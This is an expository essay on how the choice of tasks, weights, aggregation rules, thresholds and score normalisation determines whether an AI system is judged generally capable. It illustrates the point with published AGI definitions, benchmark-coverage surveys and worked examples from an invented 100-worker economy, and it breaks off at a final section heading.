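# How weights and aggregation rules decide whether an AI counts as generally capable

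## What a verdict of general capability is computed from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can handle the broad range of mental tasks people handle, at about a human standard or better. Narrow AI, such as a chess engine, does only one thing, though it may do it far better than any person. Researchers have never agreed on how broad or how good a system must be to qualify as AGI. By some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), but by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

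Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced that AGI had arrived in a 2023 essay about the language models of the time, as Musser recounts. The claim came up again in September 2026, this time about a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company released it on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the account that Siegler relays in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Within days Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has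 arrived'* (2026).

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, reviewed both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI had reported five scores for Astra: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores alone don't determine whether Astra is generally capable. Their weighted average can fall anywhere between 41.4% and 97.6%, depending on the weights chosen.

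### The five parts

To judge whether an AI is generally capable, someone has to choose a set of tasks, a way to score each one, a weight for each score, a rule for combining them and a threshold for the result.

The set of tasks determines what a claim of general capability covers, and that set has shrunk over the years. AGI once meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee and fixing a car, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025). As robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed the set to tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" ones.

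A score, written sᵢ, is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the AI does on task i, or on group i if tasks are grouped. A score of 0.7 could mean that the AI succeeds in 70% of attempts, can do 70% of the work in a group, or outperforms 70% of people. The same test can also give different scores depending on the software used with the AI. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the testers measured Astra at 62.7% with their standard software and at 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

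The weight wᵢ is the share of the final figure that task i contributes. Weights are never negative and they sum to one, so nobody can raise one without lowering another. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the weighted scores. By far the most familiar is the weighted arithmetic mean:

I = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here n is the number of tasks or groups, Σ means summing over all of them, and I is the capability index, a single number computed from an AI's scores on many tasks. Other formulas, such as the family of power means, penalise uneven scores, but this one does not. The threshold T is the value the index has to pass. For the verdict "The AI can do most work", T is one half on the weakest reading of "most".

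Moving an amount of weight d from task a to task b changes the index by d × (s_b − s_a), where s_a and s_b are the AI's scores on the two tasks. Weights therefore matter only when scores are uneven. If an AI scores 0.9 on one kind of work and 0.1 on another, moving ten percentage points of weight from the weak kind to the strong kind adds 0.08 to the index. Current systems have very uneven scores, so the choice of weights can decide whether they count as generally capable.

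### Apples and haircuts

The formula is much older than AI. An index number is a single figure that summarizes many quantities with no common unit, usually to compare two dates or two places. Economists ran into the problem of combining such quantities early on, because governments and businesses wanted to know whether a country was producing more than before or whether living there had become more expensive. A country's output includes things as different as apples and haircuts, which can't be added together directly.

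Suppose a town produces 100 apples and 10 haircuts one year, then 150 apples and 9 haircuts the next. The total number of items rose 45%, from 110 to 159, but that total counts a haircut the same as an apple. The standard remedy is to value each item at its price. If apples cost $1 and haircuts cost $20, output rose 10%, from $300 to $330. In a neighbouring town that produces the same quantities, where apples also cost $1 but haircuts cost $60, output fell from $700 to $690.

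This is the weighted mean again. Apples rose to 1.5 times their starting level, and haircuts fell to 0.9 times theirs. In the first town, apples make up a third of the starting value and haircuts two thirds, so the index is ⅓ × 1.5 + ⅔ × 0.9 = 1.1. In the second town, the weights are one seventh and six sevenths, so the index is about 0.986. The prices set the weights, and in this case they determine whether the index shows growth or decline.

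Someone assessing an AI has the same problem with software patches and lesson plans. They can use wages, the nearest thing to a price here, but a wage is what an employer pays for a person's time. People who publish definitions of AGI have mostly not said whether it is also the right measure of how much a task should count towards generality.

### What the published definitions leave open

The best-known definition is in the charter OpenAI adopted in 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI lists no tasks or weights there, and doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform, such as average workers or the best in each trade. The word "most" is both the aggregation rule and the threshold, but readers can't apply it without knowing whether to count job titles, hours or dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief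 executive, restated the mission in *Our principles* (2026) and kept AGI in it without defining the term.

In *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the charter's phrase "economically valuable". Johnson said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the phrase ranks productivity above care or ethical judgement. The objection applies as much to the weights as to the set of tasks, because care work is on any list of paid work but counts for little when pay sets the weights.

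*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) separates performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people who have the skill, from generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. A "Competent AGI" performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" at or above the 90th. The percentiles give the scores a definite scale, but the paper lists as open questions which tasks count and what proportion of them a system must master. It sketches what a benchmark should include but doesn't propose one.

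The paper gives more than one rule for the proportion of tasks a system must pass. Under the first, a system that passes "the majority" of the future benchmark can have the rating for practical purposes. Later the paper leaves the percentage open but expects it to be very high, though probably below 100%. It also says that finding tasks people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that the system is *not* an AGI at some level. A system that passes 60% of the tasks would satisfy the first rule, fail the second and very likely fail the third. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales used something close to the third rule when he told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

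In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced the two-way split between narrow and general with graded levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues had treated generality as something a system either has or lacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, adds that there is no established procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

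In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) specify nearly everything needed to compute a verdict. They define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take their tasks from a long-established theory of human mental abilities. The tasks cover ten domains, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each domain counts for 10% of the total, "to prioritize breadth", and a system is an AGI at 100%. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%. General knowledge is itself divided into five equal parts of 2% each, so history counts for as much as physics, chemistry and biology together. The scoring is less precisely specified. They list kinds of task but no fixed dataset, and expect testers to assess systems by hand with the best evaluations available at the time. They deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised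 economic know-how, because their subject is human-level AI, "not economy-level AI".

With the threshold at 100%, the weights have no effect on the verdict as long as none is zero. No score can exceed 100%, so the weighted mean reaches 100% only if every score does. An AI that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in memory storage gets 90% with equal weights and would get 95% if memory storage had a weight of only 5%, but it is not an AGI either way. The weights do affect results below 100%, which people quote as a measure of how far an AI is from AGI.

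The Forecasting Research Institute needed a definition of AGI precise enough to forecast when it surveyed experts and practised forecasters in April and May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The definition needs no weights across occupations, because a system that falls short in any one of them doesn't qualify. Weighting still matters within an occupation, since 90% of a lawyer's tasks could mean 90% of the items in a job description or 90% of the hours, and the definition doesn't specify which.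 The verdict also depends on how finely occupations are divided, because a longer list gives the system more places to fail.

A footnote to the same text gives a different definition, a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This raises the standard on each task but requires less breadth, since a system could now fail one small occupation completely and still pass. The forecast also depends on a vote, because the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, supposing it does, gave 2050 as the year.

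| Definition | Tasks | Score | Weights | Rule and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "economically valuable work", no list | outperforming humans, which ones unstated | open | "most" |
| Morris and colleagues | non-physical tasks, list open | percentile among skilled adults | open | "most", exact share open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ten cognitive domains | tests of each ability, exact items open | 10% per domain | sum of the domains, 100% |
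| Forecasting Research Institute | every mainly non-physical occupation | beating the 90th-percentile professional | unneeded across occupations, open within them | at least 90% of tasks in each occupation |

An evaluator can also report a profile instead of a single figure. Google DeepMind's later framework, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), does this for ten mental faculties, comparing a system on each with a sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. A profile can show that a system beats the median person in nine faculties and trails in the tenth, which an average would hide. But each faculty still needs a score built from many tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says there are many ways to calculate that score, the simplest being to pool the results. Pooling requires weights. A profile also isn't a verdict until someone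 adds a rule, such as "above the median on all ten".

### An invented economy

From here on, the running example uses an invented economy of 100 workers in five kinds of work, and an invented AI, because real data would bring in disputes about measurement. The example also includes a list of 100 tasks that these workers do.

| Kind of work | Listed tasks | Workers per 100 | Wage ($1,000 a year) | Share of the work AI can do |
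|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 | 10 | 180 | 0.9 |
| Office administration | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0.7 |
| Management and law | 15 | 10 | 150 | 0.4 |
| Care and teaching | 15 | 25 | 50 | 0.3 |
| Trades and transport | 10 | 25 | 50 | 0.1 |

Software tasks make up a large share of the list, which could happen if its compilers chose the tasks that are easiest to test. The scores in the last column stay fixed throughout. There are at least four obvious ways to weight them.

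Task-count weights count every listed task equally, which gives software a weight of 40%. Labour-share weights follow the number of people who do the work, which lowers software's weight to 10%. Wage-share weights follow total pay. Ten software workers at $180,000 each earn $1.8 million of the economy's $7 million in wages, so software's weight is 25.7%. Equal group weights give each of the five groups 20%, in the same way that Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally.

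| Weight of each group (%) | By task count | By labour share | By wage share | Groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 | 10 | 25.7 | 20 |
| Office administration | 20 | 30 | 17.1 | 20 |
| Management and law | 15 | 10 | 21.4 | 20 |
| Care and teaching | 15 | 25 | 17.9 | 20 |
| Trades and transport | 10 | 25 | 17.9 | 20 |
| Capability index | 61.5 | 44.0 | 50.9 | 48.0 |

The labour-share figure, for instance, is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.44. With a threshold of one half, "AI can do most work" is true of the same AI when the groups are weighted by task count or wage share, but false when they are weighted by labour share or equally.

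All four figures are correct. The AI can do 61.5% of the tasks on the list, the work of 44 of the 100 workers, and work that earns 50.9% of the pay. Averaged over the five kinds of work, it can do 48%. The figures contradict each other only when someone shortens them to claims about "most work" and leaves out how the work was weighted.

(They are all true given one assumption, which is that the AI's share of a group's work is the same however one measures it. In practice the 90% of software tasks that an AI can do might be the quick ones and fill only 70% of the hours. Then the scores would differ from column to column as well as the weights.)

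Most of the gap between the highest figure and the lowest comes from software. Going from labour shares to task counts raises software's weight by 30 points, which adds 27 points to the index at a score of 0.9. Office administration loses 10 points of weight, which lowers the index by 7, and the other three groups together lower it by another 2.5, leaving a difference of 17.5. There is therefore a fair case for suspecting that the task list inflates the AI's result. But dropping the list doesn't end the disagreement, because the figures based on wage shares and labour shares still fall on opposite sides of one half.

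If "can do" means meeting each definition's own standard, and each group counts as one occupation, the published definitions give different results on these numbers. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's main wording, the AI is not generally capable, because only software reaches 90% and no choice of weights can make up for office administration's 70%. Under the rules of Morris and colleagues, the AI passes a majority of the listed tasks but falls well short of a "very high percentage" of them. This holds with or without the ten tasks in trades and transport, which their definition would mostly exclude as physical.

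OpenAI's charter is the hard case because its wording supports two weightings. "Economically valuable" suggests weighting work by what people pay for it, which puts this AI 0.9 points above the threshold. But people also ordinarily use "most work" to mean most of what the workforce spends its time doing, and if work is weighted by time, the AI falls six points short.

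## Fixing which tasks count and what counts as one task

The four results for the invented economy use different weights for the groups, but all include trades and transport. An evaluator who rules a kind of work out of scope gives it a weight of zero and spreads its former weight over the remaining groups. In this economy, doing so changes whether the AI counts as generally capable.

| Capability index (%) | By task count | By labour share | By wage share | Groups equal |
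|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups | 61.5 | 44.0 | 50.9 | 48.0 |
| Without trades and transport | 67.2 | 55.3 | 59.7 | 57.5 |

Two of the four weightings put the AI above one half when trades and transport are included, and all four do when they are excluded. Weighted by labour share, the AI can do the work of 41.5 of the remaining 75 workers, or 55.3%. This share rises even though the AI has not improved, because the exclusion removes 25 workers from the total but only 2.5 workers' worth of work that the AI can do.

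If the excluded group had weight w and score s, the index moves from I to

I + (w / (1 − w)) × (I − s)

Excluding a group therefore raises the index whenever the AI's score on that group is below its overall average. For trades and transport, the rise is 0.25/0.75 × (0.44 − 0.10), or 11.3 points. Excluding software instead would lower the labour-share index to 38.9%. An evaluator can also count only part of a group. If 10 of the 25 trades and transport workers count, the labour-share index is exactly 50%.

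### Whether physical work belongs

Most published definitions leave out physical work. This makes sense for a definition of a human-level mind, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues. A person who can't climb a ladder may be as intelligent as anyone, and a language model fails at roofing mainly because it has no body, rather than because of how it reasons.

Another practical reason is that good tests of physical work are scarce. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, looked for robotics benchmarks to survey and included only two. Many of the benchmarks they left out test basic movements such as grasping and pushing, which an employer wouldn't call tasks. Others show the goal as a picture, or use stock instructions like "pick up trash".

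Neither reason helps someone who claims that AI can do most *work*. Driving, nursing and building are work, and a shortage of tests is a reason to report a wide range, not to set the weight to zero. In the invented economy, if nobody knew how well the AI did in trades and transport, the labour-share index for all work could be anywhere from 41.5% to 66.5%. The 55.3% figure is fair for work outside trades and transport, and anyone who quotes it should state that restriction.

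The Forecasting Research Institute applies the restriction to whole occupations, but one could instead exclude only the physical tasks within each occupation. Suppose half the work in care and teaching is physical, as is nine tenths of the work in trades and transport, and everything the AI can do in those groups is non-physical. Then 65 workers' worth of work stays in scope. The AI can do 44 workers' worth, the same amount as in the full economy, so its index is 44/65, or 67.7%.

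Sorting real tasks this way takes judgement too. Wang and colleagues had a language model label each task in an occupation as either digital or physical, with no third option for something like a conversation with a client. By this method, management is 88% digital, architecture and engineering 71%, and legal work 70%. They count 5,806 tasks in 743 occupations as involving computer use. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, used a filter meant to select computer tasks that a digital agent might assist with or automate. It kept 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. Both papers drew on the same government database, so the number of tasks counted as computer work can vary by a factor of 2.7 depending on how they are selected.

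### What the available tests cover

An index can include only work that someone has built a test for, so an evaluator who declares a wide scope can still end up with a narrow one. The 2026 survey measured how narrow existing tests are, using 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act step by step in a setting such as a web browser.

Wang and colleagues compared these tasks with the 1,016 occupations in O*NET, the US government's database of what people do at work. They arranged its contents into two trees. One sorts work by domain, dividing 23 job families into occupations and then tasks. The other sorts it by skill, such as getting information or working with computers, and has 41 skills at its finest level. They then had GPT-5, a language model, list every branch of each tree that applied to a benchmark task. To save money, they sampled 10,288 tasks, drawing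 five at a time from a benchmark until new ones added few new branches.

The model found a valid place for 91.2% of the tasks in the domain tree and 95.5% in the skill tree. When people checked its choices, agreement was 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills for 90 sampled tasks, according to the main text. An appendix instead describes a check of 20 tasks from each benchmark and reports 92% and 93%. Either way, roughly one placement in ten is open to dispute, and some disputes have no right answer, since a task like "build a music recommendation system" could be classed as media for its subject or computing for its method.

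Most of the benchmark tasks fall in the computer and mathematical domain, which makes up 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and law for 0.3%. An error rate of one in ten could badly distort law's small share, but it seems unlikely to explain the concentration in computing. The researchers attribute that concentration to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to state and easy to check automatically.

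The survey leaves out tests that ask for a single answer, although, according to its appendix, such tests already cover simple parts of many neglected domains. An index that combined them with the tests in the survey might cover domains more evenly.

Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families in the domain tree (56.5%) but 35 of the 41 skills in the skill tree (85.4%). Skill coverage is much higher because a skill is used in nearly every occupation, while each job family includes only some occupations. A single office task might involve getting information, analysing it and coordinating with a colleague, which covers three skills but only one job family. Many of the skills also include both digital and physical work, so a web search covers "getting information" even though a nurse gets information largely by looking at the patient.

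The lower figure is the right one for a claim about work. Ten job families have a weight of zero in any index built from these benchmarks, however the builder weights the rest. But neither figure shows how large the other weights are, because a single task is enough to count a branch as covered. The invented task list covers all five of its groups and still gives software 40% of the weight. The skill tree has the same problem. The benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the survey weights each occupation by how important the skill is to it. They barely cover interacting with other people, which most jobs require.

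### Where one task ends and the next begins

Once the scope is settled, someone has to divide the work into tasks. If every task counts equally, this division sets the weight of each kind of work. The invented list has 40 software tasks, perhaps with separate entries for fixing a bug in a web page and fixing one in a phone app. Someone else might merge the 40 into 10 broader tasks without leaving out any work.

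| Lines for software | Lines in total | Index by task count (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 49.3 |
| 12 | 72 | 50.4 |
| 40 | 100 | 61.5 |
| 160 | 220 | 77.0 |

The AI and the economy are the same in every row. Merging 40 software lines into 10 lowers the index from 61.5% to 49.3%, and the verdict changes between 11 lines and 12. Someone compiling the list could bring the index as close to 90% as they liked by splitting software into more and more lines.

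Equal group weights avoid this problem but have a similar one at the level of groups. If the compiler divides software into two groups, each with a score of 0.9, the equal-weight index rises from 48.0% to 55.0%. Dividing the trades and transport group instead lowers it to 41.7%. Indexes weighted by labour share or wage share don't change in either case, because the two halves of a group together have the same workers and pay as the whole. But if software's score of 0.9 came from counting lines within software, these indexes still depend on how the compiler divided the work into lines.

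Recordings of people at work suggest that tasks have no natural size. For their 2025 paper, Wang, Shao and colleagues hired people to do 16 computer-based tasks and recorded every click and key press. The recordings contained 5,831 actions on average. After the researchers merged consecutive key presses and scrolls, the same recordings contained 981. AI agents took about 34 actions on average for the same set of tasks, partly because an agent can type a whole file in one action. The researchers also grouped the actions into steps, and the steps into larger steps. For example, "create and edit stock analysis presentations" contains "create the slide deck", which contains smaller steps, down to single clicks. Any level of this hierarchy could serve as a list of tasks.

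### How the official list got its lines

Researchers who want a ready-made list of tasks usually turn to O*NET, which replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, last published in 1991. According to the National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010), trained analysts described more than 12,000 occupations for the dictionary by observing and interviewing workers at their workplaces and writing up their duties in a standard format. In the 1990s, O*NET's developers wanted broader units, so they reduced these occupations to 1,122 using statistical clustering, the old task descriptions and several rounds of expert review.

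Analysts have since revised the task lines and added new ones. They mainly use internet sources, which O*NET describes as quicker and cheaper than surveying workers. They also draft new lines from surveyed workers' suggestions, research on new technologies and information from professional associations.

According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, the current release of the database has 18,838 lines, compared with 18,796 in an earlier release. Each line belongs to one occupation, so work common to many occupations, such as keeping records, can appear many times in slightly different words. Dividing an occupation in two can also create a second set of lines for much the same work. The database classes a task as "core" rather than "supplemental" if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0. An evaluator could use this distinction to remove marginal tasks, but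 it is based on how much a task matters within its occupation, not how much of the country's work it represents.

This procedure doesn't tie the number of lines to how many people do the work or how many hours they spend on it. The earlier release had 18,796 lines for 923 occupations, or about 20 per occupation. For a related set of broader descriptions, called detailed work activities, the National Research Council reports that the developers aimed for roughly 15 to 20 per occupation. They thought any activity found in more than 100 occupations was too broad to be useful. These rules are sensible for a database meant to help people compare jobs, but they mean that a count of the entries partly reflects how many the editors wanted.

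A list of tasks can also leave out part of a job, even if it covers every occupation. The research organisation HumRRO and staff of the database reviewed 19 prominent studies of AI's effect on work. Most focused on tasks and gave less attention to things like helping colleagues and adapting to change. Workers do these things in the course of many tasks, so they may not be listed separately, and they get no weight if they aren't.

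### When one subject crowds out the rest

Question sets have the same problem when one subject has far more questions than the others. Suppose a set contains 400 mathematics questions and 100 on each of six other subjects, and an AI gets 90% right in mathematics and 40% in every other subject. It scores 60% over all the questions, but its average over the seven subjects is 47.1%. Reporting only the 60% figure gives mathematics a weight of 40%, whether or not anyone intended it.

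In the pool of 43 agent benchmarks, an average over all 72,342 tasks would give 68% of the weight to just three benchmarks, which supply 49,104 of the tasks. These are ColBench (automatically generated tasks, mostly about software), WorkArena (office work in a web browser) and WebShop (online shopping). GDPval, a set of 220 work tasks from a wide range of occupations, would get 0.3% of the weight, even though it covers more job families than any of the three.

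Many tasks in the large benchmarks are also nearly alike. Wang and colleagues tested their sampling rule by replaying it 500 times on shuffled tasks. It stopped after an average of about 14 of WebShop's 300 tasks because further ones added so little, but it went through all 220 tasks in GDPval.

Giving each benchmark the same weight would cut the combined share of the three large ones to 7%. But benchmarks can be near-duplicates too. Three of the 43 are versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether an AI can resolve problems reported in real software projects, and each version would count as much as all of GDPval.

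### Weights that resist duplicates

We still need a way to recognise near-duplicate tasks and make them share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) treats this as a geometry problem. Each task is a point in a space, and the distance between two points measures how different the tasks are. A weighting function assigns a share of the weight to each point in any finite set, and the shares sum to one.

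They require such a function to give every task some weight, to give equal weight to tasks in symmetrical positions, and to give nearly equal weight to tasks that are close together. Moving a task slightly must change the weights only slightly. Adding a near-copy of a task, or "clone", may change the weights of nearby tasks but must leave those of distant tasks almost unchanged.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a stricter version of the last rule, though it looks more natural, conflicts with the other requirements. It would require a task and its near-copies to carry together almost exactly the weight the original had. Suppose there is one distant task and a cluster of three similar ones, so that the cluster should get about half the weight. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, they count as copies of one task, so they get ⅛ each and the third gets ¼. If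 the whole cluster then shrinks until all three tasks are practically identical, the third still gets twice as much weight as either of the others, which breaks the rule that close tasks get nearly equal weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep that rule and give up the stricter one.

Their method draws a ball of radius r around each task. Every location inside at least one ball has one vote, which it divides equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. A task's weight is its share of all the votes:

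weight of x = (1 / V) × ∫ 1/N(z) dz, taken over the ball around x

N(z) is the number of balls that contain location z, and V is the volume that all the balls cover together. A task with no neighbours gets all the votes in its ball, while near-duplicates share the votes where their balls overlap.

As an example, task A sits at 0 on a line, a near-copy B at 0.2 and an unrelated task C at 5. With a radius of 1, each task's "ball" is a stretch of length 2. C keeps all 2 units. A and B split their 1.8 units of overlap equally, and each keeps the 0.2 units it doesn't share, for a total of 1.1 each. Dividing by the combined length of 4.2 gives weights of 26.2% for A, 26.2% for B and 47.6% for C. Before B was added, A and C had 50% each. Weighting all three tasks equally would have cut C to 33.3%.

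One simpler method is to sort the tasks into clusters, give each cluster the same weight and divide that weight equally among its tasks, as the equal-group weights do in the invented economy. But a small rewording can move a task near a boundary into another cluster, which makes the weights jump. An earlier proposal by Procaccia and colleagues weighted each item by the region of space nearest to it, but that can give two nearly identical items entirely different weights.

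The smoother method still needs a radius, and in the invented economy that radius can change whether the AI counts as generally capable. Suppose the 100 lines form five tight clusters, one for each group, and the clusters are far apart. If the radius is so small that no two balls overlap, every line gets 1% of the weight and the index is 61.5%. With a larger radius, the balls within each cluster almost coincide but the clusters remain separate, so each group gets about 20% and the index falls to about 48%. If the radius is enormous, all 100 balls nearly coincide, every line gets about 1% again, and the index returns to about 61.5%. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that averaging over many radii also satisfies their requirements, but someone must then decide how much each radius counts.

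They also leave the measure of distance to the user. They mention two tasks from GLUE, an older test of language understanding, as an example of similar tasks. One is judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and the other is judging whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. These are close together if distance depends on the form of the task, since both ask for a yes-or-no label on a single sentence, but much further apart if it depends on what the system has to know. The two trees in the agent survey would likewise give different distances between checking a contract for errors and checking a program for errors, which involve similar skills but belong to different job families.

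Even with a good measure of distance, sharing weight among similar tasks isn't always right. In the invented economy, 30 of the 100 workers are in office administration. Their tasks may be very similar, but a claim about most work should still count all of that work. Sharing weight makes sense when the number of similar tasks is an accident of how someone wrote the list, or when the claim is about the variety of things an AI can do. But if the tasks are a random sample of what people do all day, similar ones appear often because that work is common, and discounting them would lose that information.

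## Putting different scores on a common scale

Even well-chosen tasks need scores in a common unit before anyone can average them. Each Atari video game, for example, keeps score in its own way. *Atari-5* (2022) gives an average person's score as about 12 points at Boxing and 47,389 at Asteroids. If someone averages the raw points from these two games with equal weights, Boxing has almost no effect on the result. Improving at Asteroids by 1% of the human score raises an AI's average 39 times as much as going from zero to human level at Boxing.

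The usual remedy is to convert each raw score s to (s − a)/b, where a is the score that becomes 0 and b is the number of raw points in one unit. One extra raw point on a task with weight w then adds w/b to the index. So whoever chooses b is also choosing weights, often without noticing.

### Four common units

A pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. It already runs from 0 to 1, so most people use it unchanged. But two pass rates can look alike and measure different things, since anyone can raise a test's pass rates by adding easy questions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, point out that when progress comes more easily on one task than on another, an average rewards work on the easier one. (Item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, is one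 attempt at a correction.)

A human-normalised score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for human performance. Min-max rescaling sets the lowest score among the systems compared to 0 and the highest to 1. A standard score is how many standard deviations a system's score is above or below the average for those systems.

To try all four on the invented economy, suppose the AI's scores are pass rates on tests where guessing scores zero, and that ordinary workers and a set of rival AIs take the same tests.

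| Pass rates | The AI | Ordinary worker | Lowest to highest AI | Average AI (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.80 (0.10) |
| Office administration | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.50 (0.20) |
| Management and law | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.40 (0.10) |
| Care and teaching | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.30 (0.05) |
| Trades and transport | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.06 (0.04) |

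With labour-share weights throughout, the same AI then gets these results:

| The AI's score | Pass rate | Human-normalised | Min-max | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Office administration | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Management and law | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Care and teaching | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Trades and transport | 0.10 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
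| Index | 44.0% | 59.4% | 74.5% | 0.65 |
| Effective weight of trades and transport | 25% | 24% | 50% | 42% |

The last row gives the group's share of the total after each weight is divided by its unit, b. This share measures how much an extra point in trades and transport counts compared with an extra point elsewhere.

The human-normalised index is above one half partly because workers fail some of the tests too. Allowing for their failures is reasonable if the question is whether the AI could replace them. But the software score of 1.50 also offsets failures in other groups. Capping every score at 1 lowers the index to 54.4%.

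Min-max rescaling is much harder to defend for this purpose. The AI gets full marks in trades and transport for passing a tenth of the tests, because no other AI does better. If a rival passes a fifth of them, the AI's mark falls to 0.5 and its index to 62.0%, although the AI hasn't changed. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) makes the related objection that min-max scores don't show how far a system is from an average person.

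Standard scores have the same weakness, and they also show only how an AI compares with its rivals. An index of 0.65 means that the AI is somewhat better than they are, so comparing that number with a threshold of one half would be meaningless. Both methods also give the most influence to groups where the AIs have similar scores, which here means the work they all do badly, because dividing by a small spread magnifies small differences.

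### When the reference picks the winner

Dividing by a reference system's scores can reverse a comparison even if the weights stay the same. Fleming and Wallace warned computer engineers about this in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986). Suppose system X scores 20 and 40 on two tasks, system Y scores 40 and 20, and higher is better.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 20 and 40 | 40 and 20 |
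| Divided by X's scores | 1 and 1, mean 1 | 2 and 0.5, mean 1.25 |
| Divided by Y's scores | 0.5 and 2, mean 1.25 | 1 and 1, mean 1 |
| Geometric mean, either way | 1 | 1 |

Each system loses when it is used as the reference. Dividing by X's scores makes 20 raw points equal one unit on the first task and 40 raw points equal one unit on the second. A raw point on the first task therefore counts twice as much as one on the second, which favors Y because Y is strong on the first task.

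Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. Changing the unit on one task multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same factor, so the systems' ranking stays the same.

Economists similarly require that price and quantity indices not depend on the units used to measure each good, a property they call commensurability. In the first of the two towns that produce apples and haircuts, counting apples by the dozen instead of singly reduces the rise in the total number of items from 45% to 17%. The index based on prices still rises by 10%, because a dozen apples costs twelve times as much as one.

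The geometric mean also has drawbacks. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, has an example in which the arithmetic mean of normalised times makes either of two computers seem 5.05 times as fast as the other, depending on which is the reference. This happens if, for example, two programs take 1 and 1,000 seconds on computer A but 10 and 100 seconds on computer B. The computers tie on the geometric mean, but running both programs once takes 1,001 seconds on A and 110 on B. When raw scores already share a unit that matters, such as seconds, adding them up is better than normalising them. The scores in the invented economy are of this kind if they measure shares of work, since 0.1 of trades and transport is the work of 2.5 workers.

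With the geometric mean, the verdict still depends on the choice of reference. Measured against a person who scores 30 on both tasks, X and Y each get 0.94. Against a person who scores 10 and 50, which also averages 30, they each get 1.26. If the threshold is human level, both systems fail in the first case and pass in the second. The geometric mean also falls to zero if any score is zero, and it gives uneven scores a lower result than even scores with the same average, so choosing it is as much a decision about compensability as about units.

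### When Atari agents reached human level

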